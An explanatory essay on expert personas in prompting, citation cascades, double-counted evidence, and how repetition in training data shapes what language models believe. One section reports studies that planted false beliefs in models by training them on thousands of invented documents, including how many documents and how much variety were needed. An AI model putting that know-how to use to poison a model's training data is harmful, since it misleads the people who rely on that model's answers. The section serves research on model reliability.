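Expertise still has some value. Collins stresses in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts forecast badly but others did worse, and that statistical models beat them all. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, reports that experts beat undergraduates but did no better than professionals working outside their own field. It adds that people who did well on short-term questions also did well on long-term ones and on subjects outside their expertise, so some forecasters had real skill. Forecasting tournaments now look for such people by scoring all their predictions.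 The best of them, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, are famous because they have succeeded repeatedly in ways that can be checked.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

A prompt can assign a model a role, or persona, such as "You are a lawyer". *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions, using open models from four families. No role produced significantly higher accuracy than asking the question alone, and some lowered it. Roles from the same field as the question did better than unrelated ones by only about 0.4 percentage points.

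Zheng and colleagues found that choosing the best role for each question after seeing the answers raised accuracy significantly. But when 162 roles each try a four-option question, one can be right by luck, just as a few of 1,000 forecasters can become famous by guessing. When they tried to choose the role in advance, most of their methods did little better than picking one at random.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) helps to separate accuracy from style. On a broad test of factual knowledge, a brief expert persona lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. But on a test in which another model graded longer answers out of ten, detailed personas raised scores in five of eight categories. Science scores rose by 0.60 points, while coding scores fell by 0.65. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more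 structured format that suited the grader, because the persona added no new facts. In one example, a writing persona turned a two-sentence request for feedback into a full email with a subject line and numbered questions.

Personas can also affect how much a model reasons. Two of the models had learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Every persona improved these two models' scores on reasoning, coding and science, whatever the persona's field. Hu and colleagues think the longer prompt triggered more reasoning. If so, a user could get the same benefit without mentioning an expert.

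Other tests of expert personas are more favourable. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that they often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm, but that irrelevant persona details, such as names or colours, often lowered performance, even in the largest models. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 ways of saying "a helpful assistant". In all seven models, behaviour varied more across the personas than across the 30 phrasings, so the role has some effect beyond that of changes in wording.

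These experiments mostly used job titles or descriptions of invented experts. A renowned person's name could work differently, because a model's training data may include thousands of pages by and about that person. It could also have a similar effect to the name of a prestigious journal, which affects models' ratings of quality more clearly than their accuracy on factual claims.

### Prompts that call for great forecasters

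Schoenegger and colleagues tried 38 prompts on forecasting questions, including one that told the model it was a superforecaster. This prompt improved the Brier score by 0.001, well within chance, but made the forecasts bolder, averaging 17 percentage points from 50% instead of 13. A longer superforecaster persona also made no significant difference to the score, and a step-by-step prompt written by real superforecasters worsened it by 0.023.

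A superforecaster persona may not make a model a better adviser either. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), people whose AI assistant had a superforecaster persona did not forecast significantly better than people whose assistant was deliberately noisy, although both groups beat a control group.

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. For each of 50 quarterly rounds, they ran it with 2,368 descriptions of economists and 100 times without one. The descriptions didn't measurably improve its accuracy, which was about the same as the human panel's overall. The simulated economists also agreed with each other far more than the real ones did. Their forecasts of the current year's inflation typically had a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for the humans. GPT-4o was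 hardly imitating different people, which may be why the descriptions made so little difference.

Personas based on real forecasters may work better. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) used the backgrounds of actual participants in the equivalent US survey, and its simulated forecasts were often more accurate than the human ones. Iadisernia and Camassa report that accuracy dropped measurably when Hansen and colleagues replaced these personas with a generic forecaster. Real biographical details may help a model draw on what it has learned from past forecasts, whereas invented biographies don't correspond to any particular forecasts. But the two studies also covered different economies.

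The most direct test of famous names is *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025). Twelve models answered 334 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, under two prompts. One asked directly for a forecast, and the other asked for a film script in which Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock look back on the event and say what probability their models had given it. Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the script. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199.

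The famous names may not have caused the poor result. The script had to be shorter than 150 words, which left little room for reasoning, and the model was writing fiction. The direct prompt also told the model that it was a superforecaster and gave it detailed advice, so both versions used an expert persona. The two famous names did not make up for a poor format, but the result can't show whether they helped or hurt.

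### What the person would say

Lu had to tell the models that Silver and Tetlock were never wrong. Without that instruction, the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the two men admitted their forecast was wrong and sighed that such is life. Those scenes were quite reasonable predictions of a conversation between real forecasters, since a model told to write as a particular person should predict what that person would say, including the mistakes.

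The chemist Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for his work on chemical bonds and later promoted large doses of vitamin C against colds. Trials have since found that taking it regularly doesn't prevent colds in most people. If a base model continues an article on colds under Pauling's name, it will probably recommend vitamin C, even if it has learned what the trials found. The more closely it imitates Pauling, the more reliably it will repeat this error, although imitating him on chemical bonds would usually produce correct claims.

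A model that imitates a famous person can also copy their overconfidence. Suppose it writes as one of the famous forecasters in the earlier example and states 90% confidence in every call, to match the forecaster's reputation. If 58% of the calls are right, its Brier score will be 0.58 × 0.1² + 0.42 × 0.9² ≈ 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Stating 58% confidence in the same calls would score 0.24.

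There is still a reasonable case for using an expert's name. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes the usual intuition that a persona gives the task a context and so activates the most relevant part of the model's knowledge. If models group authors by how truthful they are, as Joshi and colleagues proposed, a respected name might also steer the model towards the more truthful group. And an expert's reasoning may be worth imitating even if their record makes them look better than they are. For example, a forecaster whose best-known success was lucky might still write articles that carefully compare each event with similar past cases, and a model that imitated those articles might do the same. The user could also ask for that method directly, without the name.

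A model's training data may also include evidence of the failures, such as old rankings, critical reviews and interviews like Denrell's, from which the model could have learned how far to trust a famous forecaster. But a user who asks it to write as the forecaster isn't asking for that assessment. A user who wants both can ask what Pauling would say about vitamin C, and then ask the model, without the persona, how likely it is that Pauling was right.

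## How much weight does a claim gain by being repeated?

A lucky forecaster and a doubtful finding can both become famous because later writers repeat what earlier ones wrote. In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They had searched the records of 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic, and found four cases of addiction. Leng and Leng report that by 2017, 608 papers had cited the letter, and 439 of them used it as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids. Of the 608 papers, 491 did not mention that these patients were in hospital, under close supervision. A language model can therefore learn the claim from hundreds of papers that rest on a single search of patient records.

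Claims also spread beyond journals. A review article reduces a study's abstract to one sentence, and a textbook repeats that sentence. Journalists and encyclopedia editors take it from either source. Chatbots trained on these texts repeat it to their users, some of whom post the answer online, so a thousand mentions of a claim may all come from one observation.

### Counting one study five times

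Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance of being true. A study then supports it with a likelihood ratio of 3, about what a single positive paper was worth in the earlier model of selective publication. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives

one study: 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%

five studies: 1/4 × 3⁵ ≈ 61, a probability of 98%

The claim's probability is 98% if five teams each did their own study, but it stays at 43% if five documents all retell the same study. A reader who reaches 98% in the second case has counted the same evidence five times. Once a study is in print, people are about as likely to retell it if the claim is false as if it is true, so each retelling has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and adds almost no evidence.

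Many sources fall between these extremes. Two teams may analyse the same survey, or use the same faulty instrument. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a formula for such cases from earlier work by Clemen and Winkler. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors of the same size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, together they are worth

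*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent sources. The table applies this to the example, assuming that all the sources report the same result.

| Correlation between errors | Five sources are worth | Probability of the claim | A thousand sources are worth | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98% | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 93% | 9.9 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 61% | 2.0 | 69% |
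| 1 | 1 | 43% | 1 | 43% |

If sources have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth at most two independent ones. The same applies when people ask several AI systems a question. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that share a model family or document collection may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages seem to.

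### Recognising a shared source

To avoid double counting, a predictor has to work out which documents depend on each other. Citations are the most obvious clue, but news stories and web pages often lack them. Matching numbers can also help. The earlier study of the turnout letter had a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Two independent studies with that standard error would give the same estimate to a tenth of a point about once in 80 times, even if the true effect were the same in both. If five articles report a gain of 4.7 points, they almost certainly describe one study. Matching numbers can't help when writers leave out the figure and just write that letters raise turnout.

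Shared mistakes are especially good evidence of copying. Leng and Leng describe a nonexistent paper, "The art of writing a scientific article", which authors had cited more than 480 times by 2019. The publisher Elsevier had invented it for a style guide, to show how to format a reference. Many who cited it had probably misunderstood the example, but 13 connected journal papers cited it as support for the claim that the compound rutin lowers blood pressure. No one could have read the paper, so the writers of those 13 papers were presumably copying the citation from each other.

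An ideal predictor would use all these clues. Ordinary training does less to make a real model use them, because it adjusts the model to each batch of text without checking whether an earlier batch described the same study.

### How citation cascades form

Greenberg's study of β-amyloid also shows how scientists came to cite the four supportive early papers and overlook the other six. Greenberg traced chains of citation through 242 papers that discussed the claim. Of the chains that led back to original data, 95% passed through four review articles, which cited the supportive papers but none of the unsupportive ones. The four supportive papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data, so they were not four independent observations.

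*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in research on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The surgeons who published follow-up studies mostly cited each other, and an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations in a network of 72 studies.

A much larger example concerns irrigation. People often write that it produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the freshwater that people withdraw. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traced these figures through 3,693 documents published between 1966 and 2024. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited as support contained original data. About 80% of the citation chains for the crop figure, and 60% of those for the water figure, ended in a document without data. Many of these documents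 did not even contain the figure. For example, at least six documents cited a United Nations report for the 40% figure, but the report does not contain it.

About 30% of the documents in each network were the end of a chain. A reader who did not open them would have seen what looked like hundreds of separate confirmations. Authors also changed the claims as they passed them on. In about 9% of the chains, someone turned a hedged figure such as "approximately 70%" into an exact one, and in about 8% someone did the opposite. These changes make it harder to trace a source by matching numbers.

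A poorly supported claim can still be roughly right. When Puy and colleagues recalculated both figures from the available data, irrigation's share of water withdrawals came out between 45% and 90%, so 70% is a reasonable guess stated with too much confidence. The data supported the crop figure less well, since the share of wheat and maize grown with irrigation came out between 18% and 50%, and four fifths of the simulations gave less than 40%.

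### Repeated reports in a prompt

Some current models can discount repeated evidence correctly when the prompt explains how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave models problems in which two sources each made three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each report was right 65% of the time. In some problems the three reports from a source had independent errors, in others they always agreed, and the rest fell in between. The prompt stated all of this, so each problem had an exact answer.

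Three agreeing reports from one source should count as 3 reports if their errors are independent and as 1 if they are copies. At the two intermediate levels of dependence, they should count as 1.70 and 1.27, and the weights from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly these. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies as 2.9 reports, which raises even odds to a probability of 86% instead of the correct 65%.

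Models may not use this ability when the prompt describes the situation in words. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote scenarios in which sources disagreed, and varied whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better record, which isn't necessarily a mistake, since the scenarios had no single correct answer.

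Repetition alone can sway older open models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 of these models conflicting tables of facts about invented people and places. Most models favoured a table from a government agency over one from a social media user. The researchers then added support for the user's version in three ways.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift towards it |
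|---|---|
| The same user's table, printed twice | 30 points |
| Two users, each with an identical table | 34 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6 points |

Printing one user's table twice adds no evidence, yet it shifted the models' answers about five times as much as naming a second user. The models were evidently responding more to the amount of text than to the number of sources. Having to answer immediately, without reasoning, may have made this worse. Telling them not to be influenced by simple repetition helped only partly. Further training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) also found that adding copies of a record changed models' choices in all eight combinations of model and subject tested.

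### What repetition does in training

A model's training text seldom shows which documents depend on each other. In a classic study of repetition in training, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took thousands of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

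People who could consult the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many documents, so those documents were probably responsible for the earlier accuracy. Models have improved greatly since then, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that failures on rarely mentioned facts persist.

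The wording matters as well as the number of mentions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could recite it but could almost never answer questions about it. They did far better when each person had several biographies with different wording or sentence order. Varied biographies of some people also helped the models answer questions about others who had only one.

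A citation cascade supplies this kind of variety. Reviewers, textbook authors and journalists each put the finding in their own words, which makes the finding easier for a model to retrieve. If nobody retells a careful replication, the model may be able to complete its text but not use it to answer a question.

Developers remove many duplicates from their training data, but this does little about retellings, because a filter that misses small changes in wording will also miss a textbook's paraphrase. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models trained with and without duplicates. For passages that originally appeared fewer than 35 times, removing exact copies cut the share that the model memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. For passages with more than about 100 copies, the removal didn't help, probably because the filter missed some near-copies. *The Mosaic Memory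 of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that models memorise passages from near-copies almost as well as from exact ones. The researchers put ten copies of a passage into the training text and replaced four words or word fragments in each. A test of whether the model had seen the passage scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for exact copies and 0.5 for guessing.

Exact copies remain common too. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) found about a hundred copies of one sentence from *Moby-Dick* in the open corpus OLMo-mix and about ten in another, the Pile. Across 747 sentences from novels, the counts in the two corpora correlated at only 0.15. The number of copies therefore depends heavily on how developers collected the text, which is unrelated to whether a sentence is true.

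### How often a false claim has to appear

A model can recall a claim easily without treating it as probably true, since it may recall the claim as a well-known myth. Training models on false claims tests more directly whether repetition changes their answers. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) took Qwen2.5 models that already knew 52 simple facts and trained them further on text about those facts, some of it false.

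| Share of the mentions that were false | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

Roughly 30% of the answers matched neither the true version nor the false one. Among the rest, about 10% were false when a tenth of the mentions were false, and a little over 40% when half were. The models therefore nearly reproduced the frequencies in the text, much as Krestnikov's models did not favor correct solutions over an equally common, coherent false rule. But some answers were still correct even when every mention was false, so the original training still had some influence. Individual answers tended to stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly.

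*Believe It or Not* describes similar tests on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, with between 500 and 40,000 invented documents per claim. The model usually began to accept a false claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, a smaller set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a large set used once. Absurd claims needed more variety. The model's agreement with one such claim was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents, but 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000.

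Variety had its largest effect on how widely the model used a claim. A set of 40,000 paraphrases of a single description was enough to change the model's direct answers, but the model used the claim much more in indirect reasoning when the 40,000 documents were of many different kinds. For example, one false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, and an indirect question asked for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

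The model learned a claim about equally well whether the documents attributed it to real institutions, invented ones or none. In the earlier experiment with TechNews and BusinessNews, GPT-3 did learn to favour the more reliable outlet, but only because other training text showed which outlet was right. Without such text, a claim may gain as much weight from a blog post as from a journal article.

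Even a few documents can lead a model to repeat a claim if the claim fits an existing story. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on text in which 100 passages, less than 2% of the total, were based on the misleading bushfire posts. In 15 of 36 answers, the models then wrote that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training, although most of the questions didn't mention arson.

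All of these experiments used claims the researchers knew were false. None compared many retellings of one study with an equal number of independent studies. To do that, researchers could train one copy of a model on 50 descriptions of a single invented experiment and another copy on one description each of 50 different experiments with the same finding. They could then ask both copies for the probability that the finding is true. If the model takes shared sources into account, the second copy should give a much higher probability.

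### The papers that models suggest citing

If models learn best what appears most often in their training text, they should suggest famous papers when someone asks for references. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, using 166 machine learning papers that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. They gave GPT-4 the start of each paper with the references hidden and asked it to suggest a reference for each citation, without a search tool.

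About 64% of the suggested papers existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the papers the human authors had cited. People already favour highly cited papers, so the model exaggerated a human habit. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for publication year, journal or conference, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same pattern.

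A famous paper is sometimes the best one to cite, and the test can't show that the model's suggestions were worse. It also doesn't apply directly to current assistants that search for papers before suggesting them. But authors who accept such suggestions make famous papers more famous, and so would any AI-written papers that are added to the training data. In Greenberg's example, nearly all the extra citations would go to the same four papers.

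### Retractions and corrections

A journal retracts a paper when it no longer considers the results reliable. If the study in the first example turns out to be fabricated, its likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1, and the claim's probability should fall from 43% back to 20%, however many documents have repeated the study, because all their support came from it. But the journal can put a notice only on the paper itself. The reviews, textbooks and news stories that relied on it remain unchanged, and scientists who know the finding only from those sources can go on citing it for years.

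Models can fail to raise the problem, as ChatGPT-4o-mini did in the test with retracted papers that Chauhan cites. The model may have lacked information about the retractions, or it may have had information about some of them and not used it when judging quality. Asking it directly whether each paper had been retracted would help distinguish these explanations. An assistant with a search tool can check the journal's page instead of relying on memory.

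Models are more likely to learn that a claim is false when the error is famous, because people repeat the correction too. In 1998, *The Lancet* published a study of 12 children by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. So many people have written about the retraction that the claim is likely to appear in training text together with its refutation. The opioid letter has also become a standard example of careless citation.

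Most corrections get much less attention, and some end up supporting the error. In 2010, Andreas Stang published a critique of a scale that researchers use to rate the quality of studies. Leng and Leng report that other authors had cited the critique 5,088 times by September 2020. Stang and colleagues checked 96 reviews that cited it and found that 94 did so as if it endorsed the scale. Their article reporting this had been cited five times.

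Correcting a model's answer may not undo all the effects of the original error. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capital cities, then trained them again on the true ones. The models again gave the right capital when asked, but they still made worse decisions in a card game that depended on it.

### When repetition is good evidence

Many claims are widely repeated because many people have checked them. Thousands of documents state that Paris is the capital of France, and many of their authors had their own reasons to know. For facts like this, a model that favors the most frequent claim will usually be right, which is partly why BLOOM's accuracy rose with the number of documents.

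Treating every agreement as copying would therefore be a mistake too. In the first example, a reader who wrongly assumed that five independent studies were retellings of one would stay at 43% when the evidence justified 98%. Shao and colleagues measured this kind of error by telling the models to count only the earliest report from each source. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent. With independent reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got worse by even more than Haiku did, as their typical error rose from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points.

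A retelling can also add some evidence if the writer chose the claim carefully. Suppose textbook authors include 40% of the true findings in a field and 10% of the false ones. Appearing in a textbook then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability of the claim in the example from 43% to 75%. If twenty later textbooks copy the first without checking, the probability stays at 75%. If authors instead choose findings for being surprising, and include 20% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, appearing in a textbook lowers the probability from 43% to 33%. As noted earlier, psychology and economics papers that failed to replicate had attracted more citations than those that replicated, which suggests that this can happen.
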